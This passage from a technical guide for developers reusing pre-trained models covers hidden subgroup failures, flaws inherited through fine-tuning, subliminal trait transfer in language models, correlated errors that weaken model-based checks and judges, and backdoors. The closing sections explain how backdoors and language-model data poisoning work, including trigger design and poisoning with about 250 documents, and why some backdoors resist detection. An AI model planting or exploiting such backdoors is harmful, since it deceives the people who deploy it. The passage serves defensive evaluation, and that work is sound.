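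Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, left out the correct labels so that the search also works on unlabelled images. Their program chooses groups that maximise the sum, over all images, of

log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(vector | group j) × P(prediction | group j)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an image's vector fits group A four times as well as group B, but its prediction fits B twice as well as A. With γ = 1, the image belongs in A, by 4 to 2. With γ = 10, the image belongs in B, because the prediction now favors B by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the vector still favors A by a factor of only 4.

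They applied this to a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups on one set of images, then measured performance on a separate set of 22,281 images. For comparison, they also divided the second set by recorded features such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

| | Groups from recorded features | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
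| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |

The 61% accuracy is weaker evidence of a hidden patient group than it seems. In that group, the network found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones, which means it marked nearly every image as positive, so the group's accuracy is almost the same as the precision of those positive predictions. Because the program used predictions to form the groups, it could put these images together even if the patients had nothing else in common. The researchers found no shared feature apart from the high scores.

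An earlier result probably has the same explanation. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found a group of 738 skin lesions on which a model had 5% accuracy. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so most of the group must be benign lesions that the model marked as malignant.

Other groups in the X-ray study are more useful. One contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index. The network found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, but its accuracy was 89%, slightly above the overall 87%, because most of the hearts were normal. Another group, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers. Nothing in the records explained some of the differences, including a 24-point gap in sensitivity between two groups with support devices such as tubes.

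Clustering can also miss failures that come from the camera or scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training makes networks less sensitive to irrelevant variation in their inputs. A sharp image and a slightly blurred one may therefore have nearly the same vector, even if the blur sometimes changes the network's prediction.

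### How often the search succeeds

Researchers test these methods on models with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such cases using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weak group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues planted weaknesses in image classifiers by mislabelling certain kinds of training image. On simple artificial pictures, four methods for finding such weaknesses detected 43% to 88% of them on average, and 2% to 9% of the groups they reported were false alarms. On real photographs, the methods found only 9% to 48%, even with a more lenient definition of success. The false alarm rate on photographs is unknown, because a reported group that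 matches no planted weakness may reflect a natural one. The methods also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one group.

More recent results are also mixed. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on ordinary networks. For each known weak group, they took the discovered group that matched it best. The first figure in each cell is the share of the discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known weak group, and the second is the share of all the discovered group's images that do.

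| Known weak groups | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds over water, water birds over land | 53%, 5% | 34%, 15% | 25%, 25% | 5%, 5% |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 61%, 49% | 55%, 20% | 60%, 58% | 20%, 20% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 75%, 58% | 64%, 26% | 40%, 34% | 12%, 13% |

Someone who looked only at the ten most typical bird pictures from Domino would think it had roughly identified the problem, but 95% of the images in the group did not belong there. The paper's own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 100% on the first measure, but it needs a network that first predicts named features, such as the size of a bird, and then chooses the class from those alone. Most downloaded models do not work this way.

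The automatic descriptions can also be wrong. For one group of errors on women's faces, Domino returned the word "man", and another tool returned "native". People can misread the groups too. In the experiments reported in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users drew different conclusions from the same group. Even when a description matched most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind.

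A search for errors can also greatly overstate the error rate within a group it discovers. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. The search may return only the other 10%, which makes the model appear to fail on every such picture.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same accuracy on the source data but different hidden weaknesses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models the maker gets and publishes.

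Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network one standard deviation above that average would get 22.1% of the pixelated images right, and a network one standard deviation below it would get 17.3%. The two could still be equally accurate on ordinary images, in which case a larger ordinary test would not tell them apart.

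Pre-training on more data did not remove the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned a larger pre-trained network 30 times, its ordinary accuracy again varied by only 0.1 points, but its accuracy on low-contrast images varied by 1.9 points. They also fine-tuned ten networks to grade retinopathy, changing only the random seed. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

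Underspecification is a different problem from a shortcut that improves the source score. Training to maximise the score favours such a shortcut in every network, whereas underspecification leaves the outcome partly to chance. A good result for one downloaded file may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture, training data and published accuracy.

### Stress tests from local images

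A stress test checks how a model behaves under one specific condition. For example, the developer can compress old labelled pictures and rerun the model, as suggested earlier for a software update, or vary blur and brightness in the same way. The changes should match what the system will encounter, such as the strongest compression the cameras use when the connection is slow.

Comparing a model's answers on each image and its edited copy reveals more than comparing average accuracy before and after the edit. Suppose a model is right on 360 of 400 images, and on 352 after the developer darkens them. Accuracy falls by only two points, from 90% to 88%. But if 28 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right, the edit changed at least 12% of the answers, which suggests that many predictions depend on the lighting.

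D'Amour and colleagues call such paired tests contrastive evaluations. These tests also work on unlabelled images, since the developer only counts changed answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass, so a paired test can't replace measuring accuracy. The edit must leave the correct answer unchanged. Strong blur can erase a fine fracture, and a colour change can affect the diagnosis of a skin lesion, so a person should check some edited images.

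To test whether the model relies on the background, the developer can cut out an animal and paste it into an empty frame from another camera. The cutting may leave unnatural edges that confuse the model, so the developer can also paste the same animal into a different empty frame from its original camera as a control. If the model's answer changes much more often with the new camera's background than with the original camera's, the model probably relies on the background.

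Image size is worth testing if the training images came from several sources. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a collection of retinal photographs in which almost every image with diabetic retinopathy was 1,024 pixels wide and those of the six other classes were 512. Width alone distinguished retinopathy from the other classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images. Even after preprocessing, a network may be able to use slight differences in sharpness that remain. A developer can reduce the wide images to 512 pixels before the normal preprocessing and count how many predictions change.

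Some conditions require new photographs, but the developer can find others in the archive. If 2% of the images come from snowstorms, the developer can search for 100 of them instead of relying on the ten that might turn up in a random sample. If the model is right on 40 of the 100, the Wilson interval is 31% to 50%, much narrower than the 17% to 69% for four out of ten. The developer has to choose the images by the weather, not by whether the model got them wrong, and should give them a weight of only 2% in the overall accuracy. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* also advises marking important groups within the test set and evaluating each one separately.

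Success on artificial changes may not carry over to natural ones. In the experiment with 50 networks, those that did best on one type of corruption were not reliably the best on another, so passing a blur test is weak evidence that a model can handle even pixelation. A natural change also affects several things at once. At night, a camera trap's pictures are darker, but the camera may also switch to infrared, and different animals are active. Software usually blurs the whole frame, while a running animal is blurred against a sharp background. The model's maker may also have trained it on the same artificial corruptions, which can improve its score on them without preparing it for real bad weather.

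### Chance findings

The more groups a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will look weak by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, and the developer tests 20 separate groups of 30 images. Any given group has a 2.6% chance of seven or more errors, or a measured accuracy of 77% or lower. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups does this badly is about 41%. Combining features makes the problem worse because it creates many more groups. Five features with four values each define 20 groups by single values, 160 by combinations of two values, and 640 by combinations of three.

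The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. Bissoto and colleagues applied this correction and still found significant differences in accuracy for 11 of the 15 groups they discovered and 8 of the 17 groups based on recorded features. *meval*, a free tool for such comparisons (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

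Both corrections make real weaknesses harder to detect. In the example with 20 groups of 30, a group now needs nine errors to count as weak. If the model's true accuracy on a group were 70%, the test would miss the problem about 43% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the model has no weakness on a small group.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by naming a few key groups before seeing any results. These can be groups where errors would do the most harm, such as patients with untreated collapsed lungs, or groups whose images are likely to differ, such as the different cameras and species in the Ontario test. With three groups instead of 20, the limit is 1.7% instead of 0.25%, and the developer can collect enough images of each group.

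The developer can still explore other groups, but should confirm any apparent weakness on fresh data by writing down a rule for membership, such as "frames taken in rain", and then labelling new images that fit it, whether or not the model gets them right. If the model's true accuracy on such images is 90%, the chance of 77 or fewer correct answers out of 100 is well below one in a thousand, so a second result that bad would be strong evidence of a real weakness. *GH-ESD* (2025) also checks whether the error rate rises steadily as the images fit the description more closely, as it should if rain causes the errors.

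Even a confirmed difference in accuracy may not mean that the model is worse at recognising images from one group. Sutariya and Petersen found that accuracy on skin lesions differed between groups but AUC did not differ significantly. The difference in accuracy apparently arose because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. In a test on chest X-rays, racial groups differed in specificity but not significantly in AUC, because the same threshold gave each group a different balance of misses and false alarms.

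## Which flaws survive fine-tuning and spread between systems

Fine-tuning may or may not remove a downloaded model's flaws. Testing only the fine-tuned network does not show whether a flaw was inherited, because the developer's own data may have caused it. Researchers therefore start with a parent model that has a known flaw, often one they planted, and look for that flaw in networks fine-tuned from it.

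### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A ResNet-18 network trained on the modified dataset learned to use the square as a shortcut for "dog". The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants such a trigger on purpose. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on other datasets without yellow squares, such as pictures of cars, flowers and food.

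To measure what remained, they added the square to test pictures that the fine-tuned network f had classified correctly, and counted how often the answer became wrong:

P( f(x with square) ≠ y | f(x) = y ).

A square can change some of a network's answers simply by covering part of an object. Salman and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with networks fine-tuned from a parent trained only on unaltered pictures. The difference between the two rates is due to the planted flaw.

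The flaw carried over to every image collection tested after retraining only the last layer, and it persisted in a weaker form after retraining the whole network. The effect on the fine-tuned networks did not depend on how many of the dog pictures had squares, so a shortcut that is rare in the pre-trained network's training data can matter as much as a common one.

They also tried to remove the flaw by adding squares at random to the fine-tuning pictures, so that the square no longer predicted any class. This removed the flaw when they retrained the whole network, but only partly when they retrained just the last layer. The results for whole-network training may overstate the usual risk, because every other architecture they tested kept less of the flaw than ResNet-18 did.

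A simple linear model shows how a flaw can survive. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For each training picture x with label y (0 or 1), fine-tuning changes the weights w by

−η (σ(w·x) − y) x,

where η is the step size and σ turns the model's score into a probability. The change to each weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If a corner pixel is black in every fine-tuning picture, its value is 0 and its weight never changes, however long the training lasts. A large weight from the earlier training will then still affect any picture with a bright corner. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken the flaw. In a deep network, the same weights respond to many features, so fine-tuning can change the response to a square that never appears, but nothing in the data specifically corrects it.

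### Flaws that nobody planted

Salman and colleagues next used ordinary features instead of squares. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal, none of which showed people. People in a picture still strongly affected its answers, even when fine-tuning updated the whole network.

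In another experiment, the parent network learned to tell old faces from young ones using images of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, the network was still more likely to label men as old. Adding men to the fine-tuning data did not fully solve the problem when only the last layer was retrained.

Salman and colleagues had selected the photographs in both experiments to strengthen the bias. For a test without such selection, they used a normal ImageNet network, which tends to predict the class "chain-link fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" when it contains a round yellow shape. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither fences nor tennis balls, then added the patterns to the test pictures. The predictions shifted heavily towards particular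 classes. Networks with the same architecture trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 showed almost no such shift.

This result is the most relevant one for someone who downloads an ordinary model, because nobody had tampered with the parent or its data. A model that has to name fences needs to recognise them, but this ability becomes a flaw when the new task has no fence class and the new last layer maps the response to a fence to one of ten unrelated classes. The experiment does not show how many errors this causes in practice, because few real pictures have a fence pattern over the whole frame.

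### When new data overwrite an old flaw

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that inherited bias is often easy to remove. They trained one parent network to tell men from women, so that it learned strong gender features, and three control parents to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs to detect each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women's and men's false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people without the attribute whom the network marked as having it.

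The gendered parent led to more bias than the most biased control for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was much more common in one gender or was harder to see than gender. It faded with more data, and the choice of parent stopped mattering at around 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

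The developer can also change the mix of the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Wang and Russakovsky varied this share in the data they used to fine-tune MoCo, a public pre-trained network, either by selecting other photographs or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones. They left the test data unchanged.

| Women among people with eye bags | New photographs: AUC, gap in false positives | Reweighting: AUC, gap in false positives |
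|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88, 46 points | 0.89, 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88, 27 points | 0.89, 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85, 5 points | 0.86, 17 points |

Part of the original gap came from the fine-tuning data, where most people with eye bags were men, so the table does not show how much of the gap came from MoCo. The gap's origin matters little to a developer who only wants to reduce it.

Adding a few pictures to the fine-tuning data can also make up for kinds of image that were rare in the parent's training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection from homes around the world with a wide range of incomes. It recognised 8.4% of the objects in other Dollar Street pictures, compared with 13.1% for a parent trained on more geographically varied photographs. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about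 13 more pictures, increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. All three accuracies are too low for practical use, but changing the fine-tuning data made more difference than the choice of parent.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent flaws because they froze most of the network. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the fence and tennis ball effects also survived training the whole network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. The content of the fine-tuning data probably also matters. Every face photograph shows a man or a woman, so fine-tuning on these photographs can teach a network not to infer earrings from gender. CIFAR-10 has no class of fences, so even 50,000 pictures do little to change the network's response to them. Before relying on the size of the dataset, a developer should therefore check whether the relevant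 feature appears in the fine-tuning data, and whether it appears with different labels.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against a simple rule of inheritance in *From Global to Local*. They took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They froze both networks and trained only a small connecting part. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

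With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A flaw that all ten versions passed on equally would not produce a correlation either. The result does show that a developer cannot rely on a parent model's general bias score to predict the bias of the finished system. Ramos and colleagues found that the average similarity between the ten models' internal descriptions of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, and they think this convergence removed much of the original difference between the models.

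*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends that a model's maker reduce biases before release, because earlier work found that this also reduces bias in the fine-tuned models. Someone who downloads the weights usually has to reduce bias through the fine-tuning data instead.

### Adversarial inputs made with the parent

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Anyone can download a public parent model and look for its weaknesses. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) tested whether pictures altered to disrupt an ImageNet network would also fool fine-tuned versions of it that the attacker had never seen. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures that were misclassified after being altered, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

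| Task | Last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96% (84%) | 89% (82%) | 6% (71%) |
| Bird species | 96% (67%) | 50% (78%) | 6% (70%) |
| Human actions | 92% (74%) | 74% (77%) | 6% (52%) |
| Indoor scenes | 89% (73%) | 55% (75%) | 7% (60%) |
| Flowers | 86% (89%) | 14% (96%) | 3% (87%) |

The networks trained from scratch resisted these pictures because they had little in common with the parent. They could still be vulnerable to pictures that an attacker designed for them. The alterations were large, up to 40% of each pixel's range, so the rates may be lower for changes that a person would not notice.

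Later work supports the general result. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made more than 20,000 comparisons and found that attackers who know only the public parent can do almost as well as those who have the fine-tuned network. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found that fine-tuning methods that change only a few weights leave networks more vulnerable to these attacks than full fine-tuning does.

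Fine-tuning can improve one kind of robustness and worsen another. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), fine-tuned networks resisted direct attacks better, but were more easily fooled by inputs made with the pre-trained network they came from than by inputs made with an unrelated network. Any statement about a model's robustness therefore has to specify the source of the attack.

Chin and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were less vulnerable when their weights and internal features were further from the parent's. Their method starts with random weights and trains the new network to match the parent's features only roughly. It drops some features at random during training and averages the weights from many points along the way. They report accuracy close to that of fine-tuning and robustness close to that of training from scratch. The networks that started from random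 weights trained for 90,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Another approach removes the parts of the parent that the new task does not need. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, search for a set of weights that minimises

classification error on the new task (measured as cross-entropy) + share of weights kept.

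The resulting networks kept about 10% of the weights and inherited 57% fewer defects on average. A defect here is an adversarial input that fools both the parent and the child network. Removing weights that are irrelevant to the new task probably helps because fine-tuning on a small dataset hardly changes them.

The choice of pre-trained network also affects robustness after fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained architectures after fine-tuning them with methods designed for robustness. Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often did best, although newer attention-based networks are more popular.

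### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's outputs without inheriting its weights. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, is told to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. The student may then name cats much more often than before when asked about its favourite animal. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

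In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and compared the answers with those of the original model. Most of their students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba.

The effect depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a common and cheap method, freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction:

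new weights = W + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank, or width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The original Qwen model gave "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32, but it was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. A different base model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect either.

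The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. The table shows how often students answered "wolf" at the rank that worked best for each training prompt.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
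| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

A developer who tested the second student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had no preference for wolves. When the researchers applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the first student's preference came back. When they applied it everywhere except that word, most of the preference disappeared.

These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but they do not show that it is harmless or that only LoRA can cause it. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not published. Nief and colleagues mainly studied animal preferences, and other traits may behave differently. Inspecting training data for unwanted content may not be enough if another model wrote the data. It also helps to know which model wrote it and whether that model shares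 a base with the one being trained.

### When two systems fail on the same cases

Two models can share weaknesses without having a common parent. They may have been trained on the same data, or the same cases may be hard for both. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of cases. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they share all their errors.

This matters when a developer uses the second model to check the first and sends every disagreement to a person. For 1,000 cases in a two-class task:

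| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| First model's errors caught | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Error rate where the models agree | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

The second model is equally accurate in all three columns, but its value as a check ranges from excellent to useless. When the two models share all their errors, the check also produces no false alarms, so the system appears to work perfectly.

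*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the observed rate at which all models fail by the rate expected if their failures were independent. The three columns have ratios of 1, 5 and 10. In the earlier comparison of two models on 1,000 images, model A was wrong on 100, model B on 120 and both on 70. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on only 12, so the ratio is 5.8. In a two-class task, B's answer would differ from A's on only 30 of A's 100 errors.

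Two models can fail on the same inputs without sharing any data or weights, because some inputs are harder for both. Suppose a fifth of the images are blurred, and each model is wrong on 40% of the blurred images and 2.5% of the clear ones. Each model's overall error rate is then 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.3% of images, more than three times the 1% expected from their overall error rates. A high ratio is therefore a reason to distrust the check, but it doesn't prove that the models have a common origin.

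Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes models' failures overlap more. In experiments with financial and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Both sets of models were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a pre-trained model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues built detectors of earrings and necklaces in photographs of faces, some from CLIP and some from scratch. Relative to their error rates, the detectors trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, followed by those that used CLIP with a new last layer, and then those that fine-tuned all of CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broad training data made the detectors built from it less dependent on quirks of the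 face dataset. With a shared language model, retraining only the last layer again led to more overlap in failures than fine-tuning the whole model.

Evidence from finished language models is more worrying. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. If two models are both wrong on 50 cases and give the same answer on 60% of them, a check that looks for disagreements between the models will miss 30 errors.

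Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models from different companies. Switching to a more accurate model to check another model's answers may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agreement on unusual errors can suggest a common origin that the documentation leaves out.

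Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the correct ones to score other models. This judge inflated the scores of weaker models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. They recommend using correct labels to calibrate each pair of judge and tested model.

Newer studies found similar overlap outside exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model. By the formula used earlier for images from the same camera, ten copies count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.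 A group of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, so taking a vote among copies would not have helped.

The wider worry is that many organisations will rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a model can make their decisions worse overall, even if it is better than each organisation's alternative. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had ranked them at random. But the firms all had the same job description, so even independent human recruiters would have rejected many of the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm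 raises the risk of such exclusion at all.

### What to test after fine-tuning

A developer should repeat the local accuracy test and the main subgroup tests on the fine-tuned network, then look for specific flaws it could have inherited. It makes sense to test weaknesses reported for the parent network, features tied to its original classes, and objects or conditions missing from the fine-tuning data. The test images have to include these features. For example, a problem with fences will only show up if some of the images contain fences.

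To find out whether the parent caused a flaw, the developer needs a network with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data. Suppose the developer adds either a fence pattern or a plain pattern of similar size to pictures that both networks classify correctly:

| Network | Answers changed by fence pattern | Answers changed by plain pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the download | 24% | 9% |
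| Trained from scratch | 11% | 8% |

The fence pattern changes the fine-tuned network's answers 15 percentage points more often than the plain pattern does, but only 3 points more often in the other network. The parent therefore probably accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. Networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently under such tests, so the developer should train several of each kind before trusting a small difference.

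A network trained from scratch helps to explain a flaw, but it often performs worse in use. In tests by Chin and colleagues, it was 8 to 25 points less accurate than the fully fine-tuned network. Wang and Russakovsky cite a finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that pre-trained networks are more robust and give better uncertainty estimates, even when training from scratch gives the same accuracy. A developer with too little data to train from scratch can use a second pre-trained parent, trained on different data, for comparison, though this will not reveal flaws that both parents have.

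If the developer finds an inherited flaw, the experiments suggest adding fine-tuning examples in which the misleading feature appears equally often with every label, and retraining the whole network instead of only the last layer. The developer then has to repeat the accuracy test, because changing the mix of data can lower accuracy. Tests of a language model should use the finished product's system prompt and several others, because a trait may appear with only one of them. A developer who uses a second model as a check should run both on labelled local cases and count how many of the first model's errors the second one detects.

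## Planted behaviour and harmful model files

Most of the flaws described so far arise by accident, but people can also tamper with a model on purpose. They can alter the weights to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. They can also put code in the model's files that attacks the computer loading them.

Backdoors and harmful code need separate checks. A malware scanner looks for code, so it will miss a backdoor, which consists only of numbers among the model's millions of weights. Backdoors are the harder problem, but a developer should check the files for harmful code first, because testing the model's behaviour requires loading it, and that code may run during loading.

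### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first described backdoors in image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017). One of their networks recognised American traffic signs about as well as a clean network, but classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed limit signs.

Suppose a backdoored network g gives the same answer as a clean network f on every input without the trigger. The two can then differ only on inputs that contain it, so

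| accuracy of g − accuracy of f | ≤ P(input contains the trigger).

If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 local images, the two accuracies differ by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a test with 1,000 images has a 1% chance of including the trigger. The developer also cannot try every possible trigger, because a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, versions. Some triggers are ordinary objects, so the attacker does not have to alter the picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that respond to a red car or a pair of glasses.

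An attacker who cannot reach the weights may still be able to poison the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 did not work reliably. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the training text.

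The main experiments planted a simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers do not know whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. For someone who reuses a model, the result means that a very large training set does not by itself protect against planted behaviour.

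### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical method can find some backdoors. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. An inspector with unlimited computing time could still tell the two models apart.

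The paper has two main results, which assume different things about the inspector:

- An inspector who can only run the model, on as many inputs as they can afford, will not find one on which the tampered and original models differ. This holds for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The hidden behaviour responds only to inputs that pass a cryptographic check, so finding one by search is as hard as forging a signature.
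- An inspector who has the weights and the training data also cannot detect the tampering, but this proof covers only particular training methods. The main one, random Fourier features, fixes a random first layer and trains only what follows. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, as cryptographers believe.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a universal test that certifies any downloaded model as free of backdoors. Neither result shows that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable. The first does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights, and the second does not cover the usual way of training deep networks.

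An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Reese and colleagues credit the paper with showing that a defender might weaken a backdoor without first detecting it, which helped persuade their programme to fund work on removal.

### Three ways to look for a backdoor

Reconstructing the trigger works backwards from the suspected behaviour. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early method for image classifiers, takes each class t in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to it. With a mask m that selects pixels and a pattern p that fills them, the program minimises

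average loss( f( (1 − m)x + mp ), t ) + λ × size of m,

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small patches. In a clean network, the patches for different classes should have roughly similar sizes. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the program may have found a planted trigger.

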